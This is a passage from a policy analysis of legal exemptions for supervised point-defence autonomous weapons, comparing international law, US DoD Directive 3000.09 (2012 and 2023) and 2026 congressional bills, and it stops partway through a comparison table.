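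The argument also assumes that somebody knows an attack is under way, but this is part of what the weapon has to determine. Crewed aircraft show why this is difficult. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* compares the Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 with the Russian MiG-31 fighters that entered Estonian airspace soon afterwards. Poland could not know whether the drones were armed until they hit something, and the article considers shooting them down an act of self-defence. The fighters violated Estonia's sovereignty, but flying through its airspace was not alone an armed attack, so the allied pilots on patrol had no automatic right to shoot them down. A machine cannot make this legal distinction by measuring speed and course.

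### The threat has a distinctive signature

Anti-ship missiles fly fast, low and straight at a ship, and few harmless objects do the same. A radar can measure speed and course accurately, so a system with well-chosen limits should rarely fire at the wrong object.

The ICRC accepts that objects that are military by nature are usually much easier to distinguish from civilian ones. In its examples, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of a particular type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

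The objection is that even a low error rate can produce a high share of mistaken engagements when real attacks are rare. Suppose a ship's gun tracks 20,000 harmless objects and five missiles during a long deployment, and wrongly classes one in 5,000 harmless objects as a threat. It would judge 99.98% of the harmless objects correctly but still identify four false targets alongside the five real ones. If it could fire at all nine without approval, nearly half of its engagements would be errors.

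Crews can reduce the risk of false targets by using automatic fire only when they expect an attack and have kept other traffic away. If only 200 harmless objects came within range during those periods, the expected number would fall from four to 0.04. Most of the safety then comes from controlling the surroundings, and the signature helps but is not enough on its own.

War also makes signatures less reliable. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, enemy countermeasures and unexpected interactions between weapons among the possible causes of failure, and considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. New threats are also harder to distinguish by signature. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second is about as fast as a light aircraft, so a gun with limits wide enough to engage the drone may also engage the aircraft.

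The usual answer is supervision by an operator, who is meant to catch what the signature misses. *Losing Humanity* cites P. W. Singer's account of C-RAM, in which the operator has half a second to veto a shot and few operators are willing to overrule the machine. It links this reluctance to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system despite evidence that it is wrong. Scharre and Horowitz also concede that operators may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can stop the next one. If so, Human Rights Watch has a problem with its own categories, because it counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to matter.

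### Militaries have done this for decades

The last argument rests on long practice. Scharre and Horowitz argue that any rule that would cover Phalanx is aimed at the wrong thing if supervised defences have caused little concern in decades of use.

Landmines are the standard counter-example to the argument that long use shows a weapon is acceptable. The ICRC treats a mine as a crude autonomous weapon, since the victim sets it off and nobody makes a further decision. Militaries found mines convenient and used them on a vast scale for generations. States agreed to limit sea mines in 1907 and landmines in 1980, and tightened the landmine limits in 1996. Many of them then decided that limits had failed and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

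Comparing point-defence weapons to mines is not entirely fair, because mines often lie unattended for years in places where civilians walk, whereas a crew can switch off a ship's gun. But this difference is a better argument for the restrictions on the gun than for the gun itself. According to the ICRC's October 2025 paper, militaries generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly keep civilians away, and almost always have someone watching. This practice can therefore support only exceptions that preserve those conditions.

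The March 2026 version adds a summary that warns of a trend towards loosening the limits on where militaries use such weapons and against what. A government that exempts supervised defences because of their record can't rely on that record if it turns them on new targets or uses them in cities.

### Which premises carry the weight

Applying the premises to particular weapons shows how much each one excludes. The entries below are rough judgements about typical cases.

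| Case | Too little time to approve each shot? | Nobody aboard the target? | Few civilians within reach? | Attack already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against a sea-skimming missile in open sea | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| C-RAM against a mortar shell beside a town | Often | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship's gun against a crewed boat in a busy strait | Seldom | No | Often not | Not always clear |
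| Fast missile choosing a warship from an enemy fleet | Sometimes | No | Usually | No |
| Loitering munition searching for enemy radars | Seldom | Usually | Depends on the area | No |

Only the ship's gun in open sea does well in every column. Lack of time explains why an exception is needed, but it does not distinguish that gun from the missile attacking a fleet. The absence of people in the target and of civilians nearby does the most to limit harm when the machine is wrong. Requiring an attack to be under way reduces the risk that a machine starts a fight. This matters most in peacetime when tensions are high, because a mistaken shot could then have consequences far beyond the aircraft or boat it hits.

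An engagement can still be unpredictable when the target is uncrewed. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch warned that encounters between robotic weapons could be inherently unpredictable and harm civilians in unforeseen ways. A drone attack on a ship whose guns fire automatically is one such encounter.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers think no exception is needed, because there should be no special rule against autonomous weapons in the first place. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a ban on them is "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They think critics confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if it cannot be used lawfully in any circumstances. Otherwise, each use must be judged separately.

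Schmitt and Thurnher use the example of the Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the 1990–91 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing it at cities was unlawful, but firing it at troops in open desert could be lawful. By the same reasoning, a close-in gun can be lawful in mid-ocean and unlawful beside a busy air route, and a commander who uses it where it is unlawful has broken existing rules. Schmitt and Thurnher add that an autonomous weapon may not be held to a higher legal standard than one that a person operates.

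This view has the advantage of not depending on the word "defensive". It gives point defence no special treatment, since Article 49 applies the same rules to a Phalanx as to a bomber. It also removes the need to call a gun "automatic" to keep it out of a ban on "autonomous" weapons.

The weakness of relying on existing law is that it leaves the hardest judgements to the military that wants to use the weapon. States review new weapons themselves, and the ICRC says that autonomous systems are difficult to review properly, particularly if their behaviour can change after approval. It also reports that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons. Two navies could apply the same law in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about whether to leave a gun in automatic mode near a shipping lane.

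The ICRC nevertheless derives most of its proposed limits from the same existing law, so its disagreement with Schmitt and Thurnher is narrower than it seems. Both sides would allow a ship's gun to fire by itself at a missile in an empty sea, and both would object to the same gun firing blindly into civilian traffic. They differ over whether governments should write the conditions down in advance or leave commanders to work them out from general principles. Because the crew may have only seconds to think, there is a strong case for settling as much as possible before anyone switches the weapon on.

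## The exemption in Pentagon policy

The United States has written some of these conditions down in advance, in DoD Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It exempts supervised point-defence weapons from one layer of approval, a review by senior officials, but the rest of the directive still applies to them. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

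### The senior review

Paragraph 1.2.c requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

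Before development, the officials check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area they intended, or else stop or get further instructions. The officials then check how the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, whether the testing plans are adequate, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look for evidence such as results from tests under realistic conditions and proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

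The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban any weapon for being too autonomous. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive doesn't ban even autonomous weapons that target people, though they would need senior approval and would have to comply with the law of war.

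### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d lists the weapons that need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
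- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel targets

These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, so one gun may be exempt while an identical gun intended for a different use needs the review.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may approve a whole "specific target group" at once. The 2023 glossary limits such a group to something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, which excludes a whole class of targets or every aircraft of one model. A gun set to fire at anything that flies like a missile is therefore not semi-autonomous, and it can avoid the review only if it qualifies under paragraph 1.2.d(2), the exemption for crewed platforms and occupied installations.

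### The point-defence exemption, term by term

Under 1.2.d(2), the weapon must be operator-supervised. The glossary's definition of that term sets no minimum time to intervene, no limit on how many weapons one person may watch, and no measure of the "unacceptable" damage that the operator must be able to prevent. A tank crew cannot stop a shot in progress from the tank's active protection system, so the system qualifies only if the damage from a single mistaken shot counts as acceptable.

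To qualify for the exemption, the weapon must select and engage "materiel targets", which can include crewed boats and helicopters. The directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

The exemption covers only "local defense", but the directive doesn't define the term or set a distance. It most naturally means defence of the place or ship under attack. The weapon need not be there, because the same paragraph of the directive also allows "networked defense", such as a launcher protecting a base several kilometres away.

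The weapon must also "intercept attempted" attacks. This condition does more than any other to exclude offensive weapons. A missile that searches for a launcher on shore before anyone has fired is not intercepting an attack, however little time its users have. Firing at a gunboat that has turned away would also be hard to describe as interception.

The attack has to be "time-critical or saturation", and the directive defines neither term. Either kind of attack is enough, so a large group of slow drones could qualify as easily as one supersonic missile, though a single slow drone should not. A gun designed for supersonic missiles keeps its exemption even if it can also hit slow drones, because the developer's intended use decides whether the gun needs the review.

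Finally, the exemption applies only to installations with personnel and platforms with personnel on board, though the text sets no minimum number. An automatic gun guarding an unstaffed ammunition depot would need the review, but apparently it would not if a few guards were inside.

The separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is looser. The weapon must still be operator-supervised and engage only materiel targets, and the vehicle or vessel must be "operationally deployed". However, the exemption does not limit the weapon to local defence or to intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it gives more freedom to a gun protecting an uncrewed boat than to one protecting a destroyer with 300 sailors. One possible justification is that the boat's operator may be far away on an unreliable radio link, but that would also make the operator's supervision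 less reliable.

### The flow chart

A flow chart in the directive reduces these rules to four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends crewed platforms or occupied installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
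4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets?

If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition procedures. Otherwise it goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse approval, the military may not develop or field it.

For a new close-in gun with an automatic mode, the answer to question 2 is yes if the gun defends a crewed ship against missiles, and the answer to question 3 is yes if the navy puts it on an uncrewed boat to protect the boat. All four answers are no if the army wants the gun to fire automatically at people approaching a base fence. They are also no for a loitering munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and attacks them by itself.

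The chart exempts slightly more weapons than the paragraphs it illustrates. Question 2 omits the words "local defense" and "intercept". Question 1 covers any weapon that the military intends to use only as a semi-autonomous one, whereas paragraph 1.2.d(1) requires that the weapon have no mode intended for autonomous operation. This difference could matter for a drone whose maker designed it to complete attacks alone but whose users intend to keep it under tighter control. The directive presents the chart only as an aid, so the paragraphs should prevail.

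### What still applies to exempt weapons

Exempt weapons skip both rounds of senior approval but must still meet most of the requirements that the senior officials would have checked. The directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including analysis of unexpected behaviour, and further testing after software changes. Lawyers must review each weapon. The military service must certify that operators are trained to use it with appropriate human judgement, and its controls must be clear to them.

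The exemption mainly changes who checks the weapon. The service that wants the weapon also judges much of the evidence about it. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation still provides some outside scrutiny by approving test plans for major programmes, but no panel from outside the service has to agree that the weapon is ready.

Two paragraphs are meant to prevent misuse of the exemptions. Paragraph 2.2.b requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that Pentagon guidance calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. Officials "should" make the record before formal development and again before fielding. They do not have to publish it, and no second office has to confirm the decision. A service that is unsure of a weapon's status can consult a working group of officials from across the Pentagon, but the group advises on this only when asked.

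Paragraph 2.12.c applies once a weapon has been fielded. It requires combatant commanders, who run US forces in a region such as the Middle East, to ensure that nobody without specific senior approval uses or modifies an autonomous weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. If a ship's crew wanted its gun to fire automatically at boats that were not attacking, the commander would first need that approval.

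On a strict reading, 2.12.c also forbids leaving the gun in automatic mode to deal with one slow drone. A captain could answer that the mode was on because a fast missile might arrive at any moment, and that the drone merely came within the gun's limits. The directive doesn't settle such cases, and 2.12.c has no procedure for reporting or investigating a breach.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

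In June 2026 a Pentagon official defended the policy by saying that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" (quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The statement is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person approves each engagement. The think tank CSIS had already corrected this belief in 2022 in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which points out that the phrase never appears in the policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

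The exemptions themselves show that there is no such requirement, since 1.2.d(2) lets a gun that fires without approval skip even the senior review.

The directive's standard, appropriate human judgement, is looser. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement at the United Nations that the standard is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. The official may have meant decisions people make before the weapon fires, such as turning on the automatic mode, but a reader of the quotation would expect someone to approve each shot.

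According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders made the opposite mistake, treating the review as a barrier to developing any autonomous systems. One aim of the 2023 revision was to reduce that confusion.

### How the wording changed between 2012 and 2023

The exemption for point defence dates from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive. The department amended it in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. The table compares the original with the 2023 text.

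| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised", with an operator defined as a person |
| Permitted targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Type of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | Unchanged |
| Installations | "Static defense of manned installations" | Installations "with personnel", including networked defence by a weapon "not co-located with the installation" |
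| Platforms | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense" of platforms with people on board |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for defending them | Exempt if the weapon is operator-supervised and engages materiel targets |
| Written record of exempt status | Not mentioned | Required through acquisition guidance |
| Waiver of the senior review | Could not remove the legal review | No such exclusion in the waiver clause |

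Replacing "manned" with "with personnel" changes nothing of substance. The new wording on targets makes little difference to a missile-defence gun, but it removes the explicit statement that the weapon must not select humans. Read strictly, the 2023 term may be narrower, because the earlier text let the weapon select any target that was not a person.

"Networked defense" matters more for ships than for bases. The 2012 text already exempted the defence of an installation without specifying where the weapon had to be, so for bases the revision may only have made explicit what some readers assumed. For platforms, the 2012 text exempted only "onboard" defence. The 2023 text also covers a destroyer whose weapons automatically protect a neighbouring ship, and could cover an automatic weapon on an uncrewed escort if it protected a crewed ship.

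The revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Under the 2012 text, an autonomous weapon that used lethal or kinetic force to protect a drone boat would have needed the senior review. The revision also dropped the requirement that semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms be designed not to select new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. Such a weapon would still need the review if it had a mode intended for autonomous operation.

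Other changes relaxed some requirements and tightened others. The 2012 text said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 text replaced this with "sufficient confidence", which is more realistic but less demanding. But the revision also added limits on the area of an engagement to the earlier limits on time, and made risks to non-targets an explicit part of the senior review.

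Officials played down the revision. One called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to an official Department of Defense account. Horowitz told reporters that its timing came from a rule requiring the Pentagon to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years, Breaking Defense reported. Calling the revision a clarification is accurate for most of the document but understates the changes to the exemptions, which some critics see as a sign that the exception is expanding. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objected that the new text kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous.

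### How often the Pentagon uses the review, and when it can waive it

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean that the military was building few autonomous weapons, or that those it built were exempt. In February 2023, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the process (Breaking Defense, 2023). Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had undergone or would undergo the review, and in June 2026 the publication still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The number of weapons that have used the exemptions is just as hard to find.

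The Pentagon can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The deputy secretary of defense grants the waiver, and under the 2023 text any one of four senior officials can request it. Lawyers must still review the weapon, because paragraph 2.9.c separately requires it and the waiver covers only the senior-review provisions. The 2012 waiver clause stated that the requirement for a legal review would remain. The 2023 clause omits that statement, and a waiver can now remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the legal review has taken place.

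The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any such waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain why it needed a waiver and say how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by issuing a new version.

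An exempt weapon doesn't need a waiver, so Congress receives no notice under section 1061 when a service decides that a gun fits 1.2.d(2). Congress separately requires reports on the approval and deployment of "lethal autonomous weapon systems", and section 1061 adds legal reviews to them. Those reports may not cover exempt weapons, because some official documents use that term only for weapons that nobody supervises.

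### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. Section 3(a) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year afterwards. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

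The memorandum doesn't mention point defence or the exemptions, and its general aims could support changes in either direction. One aim is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could justify exempting more weapons. Another is that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". This resembles operator supervision but doesn't require that the operator be able to act before unacceptable damage occurs, so a crew that switched off a gun after it had hit the wrong aircraft would also be taking corrective action.

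A week later, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked what would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops and local civilians if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he also thought it would be useful for Congress to define in law the human role in decisions about the use of force.

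As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 directive. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a detailed report of 2 December on the Pentagon's drone plans, does not mention a new version either. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the four exemptions in the 2023 text are the latest publicly available.

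Hegseth has put pressure on the ordinary approvals that exempt weapons still need. In a memo of 28 September, he targeted slow safety reviews, among other obstacles, and told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", though they must still send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

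Many counter-drone weapons protect bases, so those with a supervised autonomous mode are obvious candidates for the exemption in 1.2.d(2). Exempt weapons skip the senior review, which leaves the ordinary safety checks as the main chance to find a fault before fielding. Officials now have to account for the time those checks take. The Pentagon could speed up the checks further on its own, but it may lose the freedom to change the senior review, because a Senate committee's bill would write that review into law.

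## Exceptions in bills before the US Congress

Until 2026, Congress mostly asked the Pentagon for information about autonomous weapons. For example, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the defence bill released that December would require annual updates on which of these weapons the military had approved and deployed. In 2026, members of both chambers proposed writing limits into law, where the Pentagon could not change them by itself. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) attributes the Senate's interest to unease over the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy. In February and March, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

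Most of the bills borrow terms from Directive 3000.09, but they treat point defence differently. A gun such as Phalanx would need a certificate from the secretary of defense under one bill and would be subject to none of the requirements of another.

### A ban with listed exceptions

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the only one of these bills that starts from a general ban. Section 6(a)(3) would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy, field or use an autonomous weapon unless section 6(d) lists an exception. The bill counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so Phalanx would be illegal without an exception.

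The exception for point defence copies the directive's exemption for crewed platforms and occupied installations almost word for word. The list of exceptions also includes semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal force such as jamming, and "interception of surface-to-air missiles", which are missiles fired at aircraft from the ground or ships. This last exception would let an aircraft shoot down an incoming missile, and it does not mention supervision. The list omits the directive's exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so the navy would need special permission from Congress to put an automatic gun on a drone boat to protect the boat.

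Unlike the directive, the bill defines "local defense". The weapon must defend either a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a high-value asset, for an approved period. The bill sets no maximum for the area or the period, so a large area and a long deployment could qualify if the Pentagon specified them beforehand. The bill also defines a "materiel target" as a military object, including aircraft, vessels and vehicles. This definition excludes "an individual" but does not exclude an aircraft with people aboard.

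A weapon on the list is still illegal unless the secretary certifies that it meets the requirements in section 6(e). Lawyers must have reviewed it, and testers must have tried it in realistic conditions against likely countermeasures. Operators must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. The Pentagon must also set limits on when, where and in what conditions the military may use the weapon. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

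The secretary must send the certification to the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before fielding. It must identify the exception, the class of target and the limits on use, and describe how operators will supervise the weapon. The committees do not have to approve it, but section 3 separately requires written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior before the military first deploys a supervised autonomous weapon. A close-in gun exempt from the directive's senior review would therefore still need senior approval under section 3.

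Senator Gillibrand's office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Yet the bill lists semi-autonomous weapons among the exceptions to a ban that does not cover them. Because the conditions apply to every exception, the secretary might have to certify ordinary homing missiles too. The conditions cover use as well as fielding, and the bill has no grace period. Read literally, the bill would require the navy to have certificates for the Phalanx guns already on its ships as soon as it became law.

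The secretary can ask Congress under section 8 to permit a weapon outside the list. In the request, the secretary must explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job and how the Pentagon would prevent unintended escalation. Congress must then enact a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. This normally requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. The bill speeds this up by giving committees 20 days and capping Senate debate at ten hours. Permission lasts three years.

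### Leaving interception out of the rule

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, from July, would require the Pentagon to identify the person responsible for each use of force involving an autonomous weapon. A person would have to oversee the decision, approve it or be in the loop whenever the military meant to kill with such a weapon. For the first five years, a commander or operator would have to check each target against a second source that was not entirely AI-generated.

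No crew could make that second check with a missile five seconds away. Beyer's bill therefore exempts "a United States missile defense system" from all three requirements, along with any other defence system designed to intercept, deflect or engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its armed forces.

The exception doesn't require supervision, a time-critical attack or a limit on the area defended. Its main restriction, which applies only to the second category, is on whom the incoming weapon threatens. A gun that protects a merchant ship from a drone would qualify only if it counted as a missile defence system or the drone also threatened US forces. The bill does not define the broad phrase "other weapons". Exempt systems would still have to follow Directive 3000.09 or its successor, but the Pentagon writes that directive.

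Representative Barrett of Michigan took a more direct approach in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill in June. It would restrict the use of AI only in "offensive lethal force", so whether a gun needed human judgement would depend on whether its fire was offensive. The law of war does little to clarify that distinction, since it defines attacks to include defensive ones.

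The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, combines a broad exemption with a new review. It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping rigorous human oversight. The under secretary for research and engineering would review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and each approval would last three years.

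The Coons and Reed bill would exempt operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. It takes this wording from the directive but leaves out "local defense" and the condition that people be on the platform or installation. A weapon that intercepted missiles across a region could therefore qualify.

The exemption also removes more requirements than the directive's, which removes only the senior review. The Coons-Reed bill would also exempt a supervised close-in gun from the duties to monitor deployed weapons and to keep a way of switching them off. Its testing rules would not apply either, because they cover only systems under the general policy. A separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply, as would the directive's own testing requirements for as long as the Pentagon kept them.

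Coons and Reed also provide an exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary must first review such a weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The exception then fails if any congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. Courts might strike down that veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber of Congress cannot veto executive action.

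### Rules built around supervision

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would not ban any weapons, so an exception is less necessary. It would require weapons to let a commander or operator understand the situation, supervise the use of force, and intervene or stop it. Several of these duties apply only "when appropriate given system design", and the bill could therefore allow a gun that fires faster than its operator can react.

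Section 9 nevertheless protects weapons that intercept "incoming threats", provided that "human supervision remains part of the operational design". Courts and officials could not read the Act as prohibiting such weapons, but the weapons would have to meet its other requirements. The navy would still have to train a gun's operators and keep records of how the gun selected targets.

It would also have to report failures and near misses to a central repository, including cases where the gun selected a wrong target but did not fire. These reports could provide the missing evidence on point-defence errors, although the briefings to Congress would be classified.

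The supervision condition is weak because it concerns the weapon's operational design and doesn't clearly require anyone to be watching at a given moment or to have time to stop a shot. The bill's main outside check may not cover point-defence weapons either. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must certify any weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before the military fields it. A Phalanx could fire with nobody at the console, so it would need certification if "capable" refers to the machine, but not if the word refers to how the navy intends to use it.

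Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, from March, has no exception for interception. It would prohibit the use of AI in lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". A supervised gun firing at a missile would probably comply without one, since someone is watching it and the target is not a person. Other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to be consistent with the Pentagon directive "dated January 25, 2023". That date would fix the 2023 version in law, including its exemption for point defence, even if the Pentagon later replaced the directive.

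Senator Slotkin's office describes the bill as ensuring that humans authorise when and how lethal autonomous weapons fire. The bill's text is less strict, because a sailor can supervise an automatic gun without authorising each shot.

The secretary can personally grant a renewable waiver of up to one year for a weapon that fails the test of judgement and supervision. The secretary must certify that extraordinary national security circumstances require the waiver, and that the weapon is no more likely than trained operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. Congress learns of the waiver within five days after the secretary grants it.

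Comparing the machine with people is sensible, but the evidence could be hard to collect. If trained crews make one error in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the machine does no worse. The comparison must also be "under equivalent conditions", and in an attack too fast for people, the human error rate could be so high that almost any machine would pass.

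### Tests for civilians and for time

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, has two exceptions relevant to point defence. Section 4(e) copies the directive's exemption from senior review but withdraws it if the weapon's engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Senior officials would then have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects when many other objects are present.

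This would require senior review for a C-RAM gun beside a town, which the directive does not. But the certification concerns what the gun aims at, and a gun that could distinguish every mortar shell from every helicopter could still drop fragments on houses.

Section 10(c) is a wider exception, covering most of the bill's design rules as well as the senior review. It applies when the time between detection and the required intercept is too short for a person to authorise each engagement, and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable consequence. Of these exceptions, it comes closest to the argument from speed. By the earlier estimates, a supersonic missile first detected at 6 km would pass the time test, but a single slow drone would not.

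However, the time test is hard to apply to a whole weapon, because designers and senior officials make their decisions years before an attack and can't follow the rules for one missile but skip them for the next. The Pentagon would presumably have to decide whether the exception applied based on the attacks it expected. The condition about injury is stricter than a limit to materiel targets, since it would normally rule out attacks on crewed boats and aircraft. It might also rule out interception over a town.

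The first category in 10(c) covers systems "employed exclusively" against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles. C-RAM fits this well, but a ship's Phalanx that the crew also uses against boats may not. The second category is "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff probably meant defences against drones, but the phrase refers to the drones themselves. The bill's testing requirements would still apply under either exception.

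### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The committee finished its version on 10 June with a vote of 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). A week earlier, Slotkin had told NOTUS that she expected the text to include her bill (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). But according to Liang, the committee mostly followed the Coons-Reed bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's.

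The committee's text would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop weapons and take manual control if the automation fails, and the weapons would have to keep records of how they select targets. The text also includes the incident repository Kelly proposed. The director of operational test and evaluation would ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

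Liang does not mention an exception for interception. The committee probably kept one, because both of its main models contain one. If the committee used the Coons-Reed wording, supervised interceptors would be exempt from most of the new rules, while Kelly's wording would only prevent officials from reading the rules as a ban.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) records. On 14 July a motion to move it towards debate failed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes but got 50, with 46 against. Senators tried again on 27 July.

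The House Armed Services Committee had chosen a lighter approach. Its draft includes a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". Under the House plan, the Pentagon would have to establish or revise its own guidelines, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House text for failing to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

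*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* that the House committee released on 8 December as final. It includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, so Congress is encouraging automatic defences as well as debating limits on them. It is unconfirmed whether the final version keeps the Senate committee's review or any exception for interception. The June text is a poor guide to either question, because the House had preferred to leave the details to the Pentagon. The bill still had to pass both chambers and go to the president.

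### The wording compared

The table shows what each bill would require of a point-defence weapon that relied on that bill's exception. Slotkin's bill has no exception, so its row shows the general rule and the waiver.

| Bill | Who supervises | Which targets | Limits of place and time | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
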